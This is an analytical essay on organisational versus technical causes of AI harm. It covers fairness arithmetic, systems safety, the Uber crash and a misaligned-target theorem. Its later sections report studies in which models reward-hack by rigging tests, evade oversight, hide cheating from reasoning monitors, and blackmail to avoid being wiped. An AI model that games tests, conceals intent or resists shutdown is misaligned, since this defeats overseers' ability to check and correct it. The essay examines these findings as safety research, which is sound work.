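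Grother says the system's owner sets the threshold "to implement a policy", but one setting can in effect apply different policies to different groups. In his example, an algorithm checked whether two photographs showed the same person. At a fixed threshold, it mistook one young man from eastern Europe for another about once in 24,000 comparisons, and one young man from West Africa for another about once in 1,550.

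Disputes about bias are often disputes about this setting. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) describes one between Amazon and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The ACLU used Amazon's software to compare members of the US Congress with arrest photographs. Of the false matches, 40% were of people of colour, and the ACLU concluded that the software was unsafe for police work. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used a lower threshold than the company recommended for such a serious purpose. Both may have been right, since a police force could also have chosen the lower threshold.

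### Why the measures of fairness conflict

A better algorithm can make the choice of threshold easier by reducing both kinds of error at once, but a deeper conflict would remain because it comes from arithmetic.

Suppose an employer uses a model to predict which applicants would leave within a year, and rejects everyone the model flags. Four quantities describe how it performs for a group of N applicants:

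- p is the base rate, the share of the group who really would leave.
- FNR is the false negative rate, the share of those leavers whom the model fails to flag.
- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged applicants who really would leave.
- FPR is the false positive rate, the share of applicants who would have stayed but whom the model flags anyway.

The group contains N × p leavers, and the model catches a fraction (1 − FNR) of them. The number of correct flags is therefore

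TP = N × p × (1 − FNR)

By definition PPV = TP / (TP + FP), where FP is the number of false flags. Rearranging gives

FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV

There are N × (1 − p) applicants who would have stayed. Dividing FP by that number, N cancels, and the result is

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

This holds for any yes-or-no prediction that correctly flags at least one person, whether a person, a formula or a neural network makes it. In an example with two groups of 2,000 applicants each, half of group A and a fifth of group B would leave within a year. The model looks even-handed because it has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.3 in both groups.

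| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would leave | 1,000 | 400 |
| Would stay | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Correctly flagged | 700 | 280 |
| Wrongly flagged | 175 | 70 |
| False positive rate | 17.5% | about 4.4% |

The same share of flagged applicants would leave in each group, and the model flags the same share of leavers in each. Yet an applicant who would have stayed is four times as likely to be rejected in group A as in group B.

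The employer can equalise the false positive rates, but only by making something else unequal. If it raises group B's rate to 17.5% and still catches 70% of the leavers, it wrongly flags 280 people instead of 70, and only half of the flags in group B are correct. If it lowers group A's rate to 4.4% while keeping 80% of its flags correct, it misses 82.5% of the leavers in that group, against 30% in group B. When base rates differ and predictions are imperfect, PPV, FNR and FPR cannot all be equal across the groups. Better code cannot remove this choice, because the equation holds however the code is written.

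Engineering can make the choice matter less. If PPV rose to 0.98 in both groups and FNR stayed at 0.3, the false positive rates would fall to about 1.4% and 0.4%. The ratio would still be four to one, but far fewer people would be wrongly rejected. The Metropolitan Police's live system may be accurate enough for the choice to matter less. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, 2,067 of the system's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct.

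The employer can also change the base rate. If half of group A leaves because managers treat them badly, better treatment would do more for fairness than any adjustment to the model.

Nobody can determine by arithmetic which measure matters most, and people have reason to prefer different ones. An employer will care about PPV because it wants its flags to be reliable, while an applicant who would have stayed cares about the false positive rate. If a regulator demands "no bias" without choosing a measure, the company gets to choose.

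### When is a system free of bias?

Public statements about facial recognition show how easily people can slide between measures. The Conversation's *Facial recognition technology used by police is now very accurate*, published in February 2026, suggests that the systems now in use in the UK and US are no longer less accurate on non-white faces. It mentions that the police database software returns the right identity in 99% of cases. As a statement about finding people who are in the database, this is fair. But the same laboratory's test of the same software found, at a threshold of 0.80, a false match rate of 5.5% for Black people and 0.04% for white people. (The white figure rests on so few errors that the exact ratio means little, but the gap is far too large to be chance.)

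The Home Office said in December 2025 that the replacement algorithm, from the company Idemia, can run at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance. In 2026, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*, the government described it as having proved bias-free in independent testing and planned to make it available to police the following year. The earlier wording is more careful because it leaves open the possibility that performance may differ between groups at other settings. The police have already moved one threshold back to a biased setting after the fairer one produced fewer leads.

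"No significant variation" is also a weaker finding than it sounds. The National Physical Laboratory would call a system equitable if there is no variation between groups, if the variation is not statistically significant, or if it makes no practical difference to the people affected. Statistical significance depends partly on the size of the test, so a small test may miss a gap that would affect thousands of people in a national database, and a very large one may detect a gap too small to matter. The laboratory also found that the mix of people police search for can matter more than bias in the algorithm. For the same software at a threshold of 0.7, it calculated that Black women would make up 37% of the top false matches if police searched for every group equally often, and 9% if the searches followed arrest numbers.

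### How the harms came to light

These choices are organisational causes, but technical tests, rather than reviews of organisations' policies, revealed the worst of the harm. Buolamwini and Gebru graded faces and counted mistakes. Obermeyer and colleagues compared risk scores with patients' actual health and found a problem the developers had worried about but missed. The police chiefs acted because a laboratory had run thousands of searches and sorted the errors by group. Good managers could have commissioned each of these tests earlier, but they would still have needed the tests to find the harm.

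The remedies also relied on knowing what a change would do. A developer who learns that cost is being used as a proxy for illness can predict which patients will move up the list when the target changes. Anyone with a set of stored similarity scores can calculate the effect of a new threshold before adopting it. In the police case, the higher threshold reduced the bias as expected, and the council reversed it for other reasons. Such predictions are fairly easy for scoring software because it produces a single output, which can usually be compared with a right answer. Knowing that people chose the training data is much less useful to a developer or a regulator when nobody can say how different choices would have changed the model's behaviour.

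## What do accident investigations show about organisations?

An accident investigator starts from one event and works backwards, asking what the machine did, who was watching it and what the company had decided months earlier. Researchers have studied aircraft crashes, reactor accidents and rocket failures this way for decades. The theory they built, safety science, offers the best-developed argument for looking at organisations first.

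The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems are so complicated, and their parts so tightly linked, that small events will eventually combine in a way nobody foresaw and cause an accident. He called these accidents normal because the system's structure makes them possible, however rare they are. As Kroll and colleagues recount, Perrow also criticised a common way of estimating risk, in which engineers multiply together each part's small probability of failure and then ignore the tiny result.

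Multiplying like this assumes that the parts fail independently. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) describes an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected its cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The aircraft had fans and valves to carry smoke away, but the battery fault also led to a loss of power to the system that worked the valves.

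The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, when a rubber seal failed in the cold. Some engineers had known that it might, and a few repeatedly warned against launching in such low temperatures, but NASA and its contractor were under pressure and went ahead. Vaughan uses the term "normalisation of deviance" for what happens when an organisation notices a defect, sees nothing bad follow, and comes to accept it.

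The engineer Nancy Leveson is the leading figure in systems safety. Her central observation is that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification. Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose landing legs produced false signals as they unfolded. Engineers expected these signals, but nobody had included them in the software's requirements, so the software registered a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. In another case, a car rental company in Washington state fitted an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When customers took the cars on a ferry, the ferry's motion triggered the device.

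If complexity causes accidents, as Perrow argues, each new safeguard may add to the danger. Leveson argues, and Kroll and colleagues accept, that a safeguard helps when engineers derive it from an explicit model of the whole system and keep checking it against that model. Redesigning the system to remove the hazard is better.

### The control loop, step by step

Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, acts on some process and receives feedback from it. The controller has a process model, which is its current picture of the state of the process, and rules for choosing what to do next. Accidents often happen when this model is wrong. Thomas (2020), in *STPA intro*, gives the case of an airliner that hit a sea wall after the pilot raised its nose at low speed, believing that the engines' thrust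 was increasing or soon would be.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) turns this idea into a procedure for finding hazards in advance. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) divides the procedure into four steps. The train door example in *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* makes them easy to follow.

1. **Define the purpose.** Analysts name the losses they want to prevent, such as injuries to passengers, and the hazards that could lead to them. One hazard is a door that opens while the train is moving. Another is a door that stays shut during a fire.
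2. **Model the control structure.** The door controller has four commands: open, stop opening, close and stop closing. Sensors report the door's position and whether anyone is in the way. Other inputs report whether the train is moving, whether it is level with a platform and whether there is an emergency.
3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** For each command, analysts ask when it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Opening the doors is dangerous on a moving train, and failing to open them is dangerous in an evacuation.
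4. **Find loss scenarios.** Analysts then ask how each unsafe action could come about. A faulty sensor might report that a rolling train has stopped. Or every part might work while the rule is wrong: a controller that opens doors only at platforms will trap people if the train catches fire in a tunnel.

Every item in the door controller's process model can also take the value "unknown", so the designers must decide what the controller should do when information is missing.

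The same control loop appears at higher levels. Managers control operators through training and rules, and get feedback from reports and audits. Regulators do something similar with companies. An analyst can therefore treat a manager who never reads the audits much like a door controller with a broken sensor, since both are missing feedback.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

At 9.58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed Elaine Herzberg at 39 mph in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any pedestrian crossing. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own automated driving system, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents to establish their causes, without assigning legal blame. Its report, *Collision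 Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash almost second by second.

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle and then as an unknown object, switched between those labels several times, and then settled briefly on a bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was walking towards the car's lane. It treated unknown objects as stationary and generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would continue along that lane.

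The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The operator got no warning during the delay. Uber had also designed the software not to brake hard if braking could soften a crash but not prevent it. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before the car hit her, the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown.

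The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's crossing with the factory braking active. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but track tests by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, also found that the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

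The operator was streaming a television programme on a phone. She was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to begin responding in time to prevent the crash.

Uber had made this kind of inattention more likely and harder to notice. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two employees, one watching the road and the other recording events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but managers seldom looked at the recordings unless someone reported a problem. Even these occasional checks had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules in less than a year. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings. Uber's test group had no safety division or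 formal safety plan, and its head of operations was also its safety manager but had no experience in safety management.

The NTSB did not use Leveson's method, but its findings fit the control loop well.

| Controller | What was wrong with its information | What it failed to do |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Wrong labels and no record of Herzberg's path | Brake in time |
| Operator | Eyes on a phone | Take over |
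| Uber's managers | Little feedback on whether operators were watching | Enforce attention or keep a backup |
| State of Arizona | No safety application to review | Require a plan for managing the risks |

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed three failings by Uber as contributing causes: poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a lack of adequate measures against their complacency. It attributed all three to an inadequate "safety culture", the shared values and habits that shape how an organisation handles safety. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there, which drugs may have affected, and the state's insufficient oversight. In Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019), the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, emphasised the company's role, calling the collision "the last link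 of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber.

Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide. Kroll and colleagues call someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", a borrowed term for a person who absorbs the blame when a larger system fails. The NTSB's evidence gives this criticism some support. People are very poor at watching for rare failures in automation, and they get worse as the automation improves. Uber relied on a person to do this alone at night, on a route its cars had already driven about 50,000 times.

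Better software could also have prevented Herzberg's death. Uber simulated the crash with a later version that kept an object's tracking history when its label changed and allowed for people crossing anywhere. This version identified her 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. An attentive operator could have prevented the crash too, as could the factory brakes in most of Volvo's simulations. The tests show that managers had several ways to prevent the crash, some of which needed no breakthrough in machine perception, but not that Uber's management was a bigger cause than its software. Uber's training even prepared operators for pedestrians crossing away from crossings, though its software made little allowance for them.

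### Lessons from past disasters

Kroll and colleagues looked for the organisational conditions that recur in cases like this. They drew on histories and investigations of well-known disasters, sorted the conditions into six kinds, and looked for equivalents in AI. Their study was qualitative and did not estimate how often each condition leads to an accident.

| Organisational hazard | Past example | Equivalent in AI |
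|---|---|---|
| Poor perception of risk | Challenger | Treating benchmark scores as proof of safety |
| Harmful incentives | Boeing 737 MAX | Rewarding releases while safety reviewers have no veto |
| Permanent rush | Chernobyl | Racing competitors and selling test versions as infrastructure |
| No bad news | Silicon Valley Bank | Sidelining research on harms |
| Mistaking safe parts for a safe system | Chernobyl | Leaving safety to filters and guard models |
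| Passing responsibility down | The Uber crash | Blaming the "human in the loop" |

The bank's risk department ran a stress test that revealed a weakness to rising interest rates, and then changed the assumptions in its model. Rates rose, and the bank's bonds lost value. About two and a half years after the change, those losses set off the run that destroyed the bank.

Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem in the 737 MAX had already performed well in a military tanker. The airliner's version had important differences, which Boeing did not explain to pilots, and fatal crashes followed. Essex Police made a similar mistake, with less serious consequences, when it relied on tests of other companies' face recognition software. The Therac-25, a hospital radiation machine, killed and injured patients in the 1980s. Its software contained dangerous errors, but people discounted reports of incidents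 because they were overconfident in the design and had assessed the risks poorly. The deaths in the 737 MAX and Therac-25 cases would not have happened without a technical fault, but in each case an organisation also allowed the fault to reach people or to go on harming them.

Kroll and colleagues go further and "reject questions of risk 'from AI,'" whether they concern AI as a disaster in itself or hypothetical future inventions. They argue that risk arises when components interact in particular real systems, and that talk of AI as the danger distracts from this. But it can still help to look for the danger in the model, even if a model does harm only in some setting. Nuclear engineers can discuss the risk from a reactor design without supposing that the reactor runs itself. The risk also isn't limited to hypothetical inventions, since models broke into real systems in 2026.

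The list also doesn't say how much each hazard adds to the risk. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, reviewed methods of risk evaluation and found none with an explicit term for how well people, technology and organisation fit together. The standard expression is

R = {⟨sᵢ, fᵢ, cᵢ⟩}

where each sᵢ is a possible accident, fᵢ its likelihood and cᵢ its consequences. Flehmig and colleagues put a new factor in front, with a value above 0 and up to 2. A value below 1 means that a good fit reduces the risk, and a value above 1 means that a poor fit increases it. They illustrated the idea with a system for refuelling ships with liquid hydrogen, but did not calibrate the scale against accident records. If the factor is an ordinary multiplier, even the worst-run organisation can only double the risk, which seems arbitrary. The organisation also affects the original terms,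 since removing a second operator raises the likelihood of a crash. Analysts would have to avoid counting that effect twice.

### The trouble with studying only disasters

A list drawn from disasters is open to a well-known bias. Suppose 80 of 100 technology companies are always in a rush, and four of those 80 suffer a disaster, as does one of the other 20. An investigator who studied only the disasters would find rushing in 80% of them, even though the disaster rate is 5% in both groups and rushing makes no difference. Rushing probably does make a difference in reality, but a collection of disasters can't establish how much.

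Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in the 18 months before Herzberg's death, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. A manager reading a list of these in February 2018 would have seen little sign of danger to pedestrians, though operators' reports and the phone violations should have prompted questions.

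Researchers can partly correct for this bias by studying organisations that run dangerous operations safely for long periods. Kroll and colleagues cite work on such "high-reliability organisations", which sometimes perform well with unreliable equipment because they treat small anomalies as information.

Another check is to analyse a system without knowing whether it failed. Leveson and Thomas report evaluations of this kind, and say that in some cases only STPA found the cause of an accident that the analysts had not been told about. This is better evidence than a retrospective explanation, but it comes from the method's developers, and finding a cause in an analysis does not ensure that the accident would be prevented.

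### When a component has no full specification

Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, uses systems safety to criticise the first full *International AI Safety Report*, published in early 2025. Dobbe mainly objects that the report confuses safety with the reliability of a model's outputs. Reliability isn't sufficient for safety, because an accurate face recognition system can help someone persecute a minority. It isn't necessary either, because aviation can still be safe when weather models make mistakes. Fresh measurements correct the forecasts, and pilots train for sudden changes.

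Dobbe also applies Leveson's "curse of flexibility" to general-purpose AI. Steel and concrete limit what a bridge builder can attempt, but software developers face no such physical limits and can keep adding functions and patches until nobody understands the result. Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction, and that many safety-critical settings should use simpler models or other solutions.

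Technical safety researchers can object that these methods were developed for a different kind of component. An aircraft valve has a written specification, so an engineer can say exactly what counts as working correctly. Developers can specify a model's training target and describe how they want it to behave, but nobody can write down everything it will do. A model working as an agent may also pursue a task in a way nobody has considered. This makes the third step of STPA much harder. The train door has four commands to examine, while an agent that can write and run code can combine its commands in almost endless ways. Kroll and colleagues leave open whether the method needs changing for systems that developers specify through examples instead of procedures.

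The Uber software is only a partial test of the objection. The system used machine learning, but people had deliberately written the braking delay and the rule that discarded Herzberg's tracking history. Engineers could change these rules once investigators had found them.

Systems safety researchers reply that a component nobody can fully specify is itself a hazard, and that managers choose to accept it. Dobbe says managers can either arrange the rest of the system so that unsafe outputs cannot lead to harm, or reconsider using the model. The first option doesn't require a list of everything the model might do, because a company can withhold internet access or the password to a live database whatever commands the model produces. Conventional parts can behave unexpectedly too. Kroll and colleagues mention a space shuttle mission on which a crack made a diode behave like a capacitor, so that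 different control modules read the same sensors differently.

This is a good answer to a company that says it can't be responsible for behaviour it did not foresee, because the company knew it could not foresee everything and deployed the model anyway. It is a weaker argument that the problem is mainly organisational, because Dobbe's advice to use simpler models depends on a technical fact about complicated ones. If researchers learned to specify and check large models, the advice would change. The two fields already overlap somewhat. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of international research priorities for AI safety, lists system safety assessment alongside the assessment of loss-of-control risks.

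External limits also work differently on a capable agent, because it may look for a way around a limit that blocks its task, which a valve cannot do. Whether a limit is strong enough therefore depends partly on the model's abilities, which can change with each new version. Managers also need some idea of how large a hazard is before they can sensibly accept it. Uber could have estimated how often its operators looked at their phones by watching a sample of its own recordings, but an AI developer has no comparable way to find out everything a new model might do.

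## Which failures would remain in a well-run organisation?

Technical safety researchers argue that even a careful developer can produce an unsafe model, because it chooses the data, the target and the rewards but not the behaviour that results. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes language models as "grown, not built". Nobody can yet predict reliably what a finished model will do in situations that training and testing left out.

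A well-run organisation, for this question, is one that builds advanced models, honestly tries to make them safe and uses every method known at the time. This is a fairer standard than avoiding all risk. A company could avoid all model failures by never training a model, so the stricter standard would make every failure count as organisational.

People also disagree about what counts as a failure. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three things researchers mean by "alignment". Some mean that a model reliably does what people ask. Others mean that its use doesn't worsen social problems such as inequality or misinformation. A third group, worried about future systems taking control from humans, means that a system isn't working towards outcomes people would reject. These standards can conflict. A model that makes fewer false statements is more reliable and may spread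 less misinformation, but a researcher worried about takeover may object that it has become more capable while its aims are no safer. The experiments in this debate mostly concern models that cheat, sabotage or blackmail, behaviour that nearly everyone would call a failure.

### A target with something missing

The hospital software that predicted cost instead of illness had a bad target from the start. Other targets are reasonable at first but become harmful as a system gets better at maximising them. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) identifies conditions under which this must happen.

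In one mathematical model, a person cares about several things, but a machine's target includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one thing eventually means less of another. The machine keeps changing the world to raise its score on that target towards the maximum the resources allow.

Suppose an AI agent divides 30 hours of work a week on an app between new features (x₁), speed (x₂) and security (x₃). The real value of this work to the app's owner is

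U = ln x₁ + ln x₂ + ln x₃

where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra hour on a task adds less than the hour before. Security is hard to measure, and the owner leaves it out of the agent's target:

P = ln x₁ + ln x₂

| Hours on features, speed and security | Target (P) | Real value (U) |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 20 | 3.22 | 6.21 |
| 10, 10, 10 | 4.61 | 6.91 |
| 12, 12, 6 | 4.97 | 6.76 |
| 14.5, 14.5, 1 | 5.35 | 5.35 |
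| 14.95, 14.95, 0.1 | 5.41 | 3.11 |

If the agent starts with too much time on security, its first changes raise both the target and the real value, and an owner who looked at the results would be pleased. Once each task gets 10 hours, further cuts to security raise the target but lower the real value. Cutting security to 1 hour and giving the other two tasks 14.5 hours each raises the target from 4.61 to 5.35, while the real value falls from 6.91 to 5.35.

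A little calculus shows why the agent doesn't stop at 10. If features and speed get x hours each, security gets 30 − 2x, and the slopes of the two quantities are

dP/dx = 2/x

dU/dx = 2/x − 2/(30 − 2x)

The first slope is always positive, so taking another hour from security always improves the target. The second slope is zero at x = 10 and negative beyond that. In the last row of the table, the agent gains 0.06 on its target but reduces real value to the owner by 2.24.

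Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a general version. Their condition is that, for every level of value u, the set of feasible states of the world worth at least u to the person is compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable. If the condition holds, and something the target leaves out can fall low enough, then maximising any fixed target of this kind eventually takes the person's real value below any chosen level, whichever algorithm the machine uses. Diminishing returns under a fixed budget, as in the app example, are enough to meet the condition.

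The theorem requires that something "can fall low enough", and an organisation can sometimes prevent that. If the owner insists on at least 8 hours of security work, the agent settles at (11, 11, 8), and the real value is 6.88, almost the best possible. This simple management rule prevents nearly all the damage without changing the target. But the owner has to know that security needs protecting, so the theorem is most worrying for things that nobody thought to protect.

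*Consequences of Misaligned AI* offers two remedies. One is to make the machine leave everything outside its target unchanged, which is hard when the list of such things is long and partly unknown. The other is for the person to watch what happens and keep revising the target so that, at each stage, it contains whatever adds the most value per extra unit of resources. At (14.5, 14.5, 1), another hour is worth about 1 if spent on security and 0.07 if spent on features, so the owner should switch the target to security.

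This second remedy, which resembles ordinary good management, works only if the machine does not waste resources or change things faster than the person can react, and does not hinder the person from changing its target. Managers can influence some of these conditions, for example by slowing the work down, but whether a capable agent would leave its overseers free to change its target depends partly on the agent.

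The theorem also has a more social reading, which Hadfield-Menell presented at a Stanford meeting in 2023, according to Valenzuela and Harding's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024). If features, speed and security matter to three different groups of people, the same mathematics implies that a group whose interests the target ignores will miss the benefits and end up worse off than before. Hadfield-Menell used this to argue that more people should take part in developing AI, a familiar socio-technical demand.

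Some people at the workshop questioned how well the theorem fits real systems, since it may fail if the things people value depend on each other. For example, if insecure apps also ran slowly, an agent maximising speed would have to make them secure. The theorem also describes what happens if optimisation continues for long enough, without specifying how long, and developers revise their targets between models and sometimes during training. The theorem is therefore good evidence that an incomplete target becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable, but developers can't use it to predict whether next year's model will be dangerous.

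### When a model learns more than the lesson

Even if the target were complete, a model could score well on it throughout training and still behave badly in new situations, because many different patterns of behaviour would have earned the same score. Jha and colleagues note that the goals a system ends up with may differ from the ones its developers specified.

In the experiment *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers trained models on examples of reward hacking in tasks where cheating did only minor harm, then tested them on tasks where cheating did serious harm. Successful reward hacking on the serious tasks rose from 28% to 78%.

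Even models trained only on tasks where nobody was overseeing the work became more willing to cheat when this required them to evade oversight, and the success rate rose from 23% to 50%.

These effects are large, but the tasks were all synthetic and had a similar structure, though their content varied. The models may have learned that exercises of this type call for cheating, which would be much less alarming than a general willingness to do harm. The effect was bigger in GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, than in its smaller version, so it may not fade as models improve. Even without the extra training, Claude Sonnet 4.0, Gemini 3 Pro and o4-mini successfully cheated on more than half of the tasks where cheating meant both causing serious harm and evading oversight.

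"Emergent misalignment" is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on something narrow, as when a model trained to write insecure code goes on to give harmful advice about unrelated subjects. Ordinary training could have the same effect, because a developer may reward a model for cheating without noticing.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* shows how easily this could happen. The experiment uses reinforcement learning on programming problems, with three loopholes in the tests:

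- The model can redefine what "equal" means, so that its answer counts as equal to any correct answer.
- It can make the program quit early with a code that signals success, before the tests have checked anything.
- It can alter the testing software so that the report reads "passed".

Each of these earns the reward without solving the problem. The design follows work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who found in November 2025 that a model became broadly misaligned once it had learned to reward hack. The word "some" in the later experiment's title suggests a more limited effect outside a company's own training setup.

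A competent engineer could find and close all three loopholes, so leaving them open is an ordinary organisational failure. It is much harder to predict that a model which learns to fake test results might also behave worse in conversations unrelated to programming. Before the experiment was run, an organisation that knew about the loopholes could reasonably have considered them a minor nuisance.

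### How a penalty can teach concealment

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour, because a model that is about to cheat often writes that it will. They could also penalise the model whenever it writes about cheating.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run in which Google had done this by accident, when a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any model that Google released. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the measurements, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of reward hacks that the model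 did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

The 61% figure is easy to misread because it measures words, not hacks. If the 26% rise reflects the real number of hacks, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The model would not have mentioned 11 of the first 100 or 46 of the later 126, so the number it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to about 80. A monitor that searched for suspicious words would report a big improvement, even though cheating had risen by a quarter and the number of unmentioned hacks had roughly quadrupled.

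In an invented example, a model faces a hard problem that it can solve honestly 30% of the time. A correct answer and a successful hack each earn 1 point. The developer deducts 0.8 points whenever the model's reasoning mentions hacking.

| Behaviour | Average score |
|---|---|
| Try honestly | 0.3 |
| Hack and mention it | 0.2 |
| Hack and don't mention it | 1.0 |

The penalty makes honest work score higher than open cheating, but silent cheating scores higher than both, and training strengthens whatever scores highest. To discourage silent cheating, the developer would need to penalise the hack itself, which requires a way to detect hacks that the model doesn't mention.

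Google also did a similar run in which the model's reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, and talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty on the reasoning made the model stop mentioning hacking. Dragan and Popa cited the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The outcome was predictable from earlier research. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) had reported that penalising "bad thoughts" fails to stop most misbehaviour and leads models to hide their intent. It advised developers against putting strong pressure on the reasoning of advanced models. It also noted that such pressure may improve short-term performance, which could tempt a company in a hurry to ignore the advice.

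### Can developers teach better behaviour?

Developers can change how models behave, sometimes with surprisingly little data. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers, provides the best recent evidence.

One known failure appeared in a fictional test where a Claude model works as an agent with access to a company's email. The model learns that the company is about to wipe it, and that the man responsible is having an affair. Models from the Claude 4 family sometimes threatened to expose him. Other companies' models also behaved very badly in similar tests.

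Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the behaviour. Anthropic's safety training might have rewarded it by accident, or the behaviour might have spread from some other part of training. They now favour the third explanation, that the safety training had a gap. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations with a user, and none of it showed a model using tools to act on its own. In an unfamiliar setting, the model fell back on what it had learned from the text it was first trained on, including science fiction about dangerous AI. One piece of evidence for this is that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one of the tests when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

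They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples. The misalignment rates below are averages over three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with the model behaving well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with the model also explaining its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
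| A larger set with reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Showing the model thousands of examples of good behaviour in nearly the same situation helped only a little, and explanations helped much more. The advice data had the greatest effect for its size, even though somebody else faces the dilemma in those examples and the model never has to act.

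In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues also cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% with a combination of documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave, and stories about well-behaved AIs. They are still unsure what the stories need to contain.

These results weaken the claim that developers have no control over what training produces. But the researchers got them by trying many sets of examples and keeping what worked, rather than by calculating the results in advance. A small change to the method could have a large effect. When they left out a final step, in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit the constitution better, the misalignment rate was 19% instead of 1%. They say that gaps in their understanding limit how well they can predict the effects in new settings.

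Improvement on a test can also be misleading. Training models directly on dilemmas like those in the tests reduced misbehaviour on those tests but did not improve results on separate automated audits. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly this way, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from its training, however, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training. A company that looked only at the blackmail test would have thought the two models about equally safe.

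The same caution applies to faster methods. According to the German magazine article *Alignment sofort automatisiert*, an Anthropic system that devises and tests its own training methods improved models' scores on all ten kinds of misbehaviour it tackled, without making the models less capable. Each score came from a benchmark for one kind of misbehaviour, and the article points out that the results do not show better behaviour outside those ten kinds.

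Even a perfect score leaves room for failure. If a model misbehaves at a rate p, the chance of seeing nothing wrong in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives, for large n,

p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 clean tests, a developer can be fairly confident only that the rate of misbehaviour is below about 0.3%. At that rate, a model that faced a million similar situations would misbehave about 3,000 times. A company can lower the 0.3% limit by paying for more tests, but extra tests of the same kind help much less with situations that don't resemble them, which is where Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worst. Although Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests, Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour that their tests don't detect.

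### "But the company chose the training"

A defender of the socio-technical view can reply that all these failures began with a choice. Somebody at Google set up the penalty, and Anthropic decided what to put in its safety training. If a company is responsible for its choices, what its models learn is an organisational matter too.

The reply is right that people made the choices, but whether better management would have prevented the harm depends on what the company could have known. Good management can prevent harm from a choice whose effects the developer could have foreseen, either from earlier research or by testing the change on a small scale. If no method available at the time could have revealed the effects, even a careful company will discover them only afterwards.

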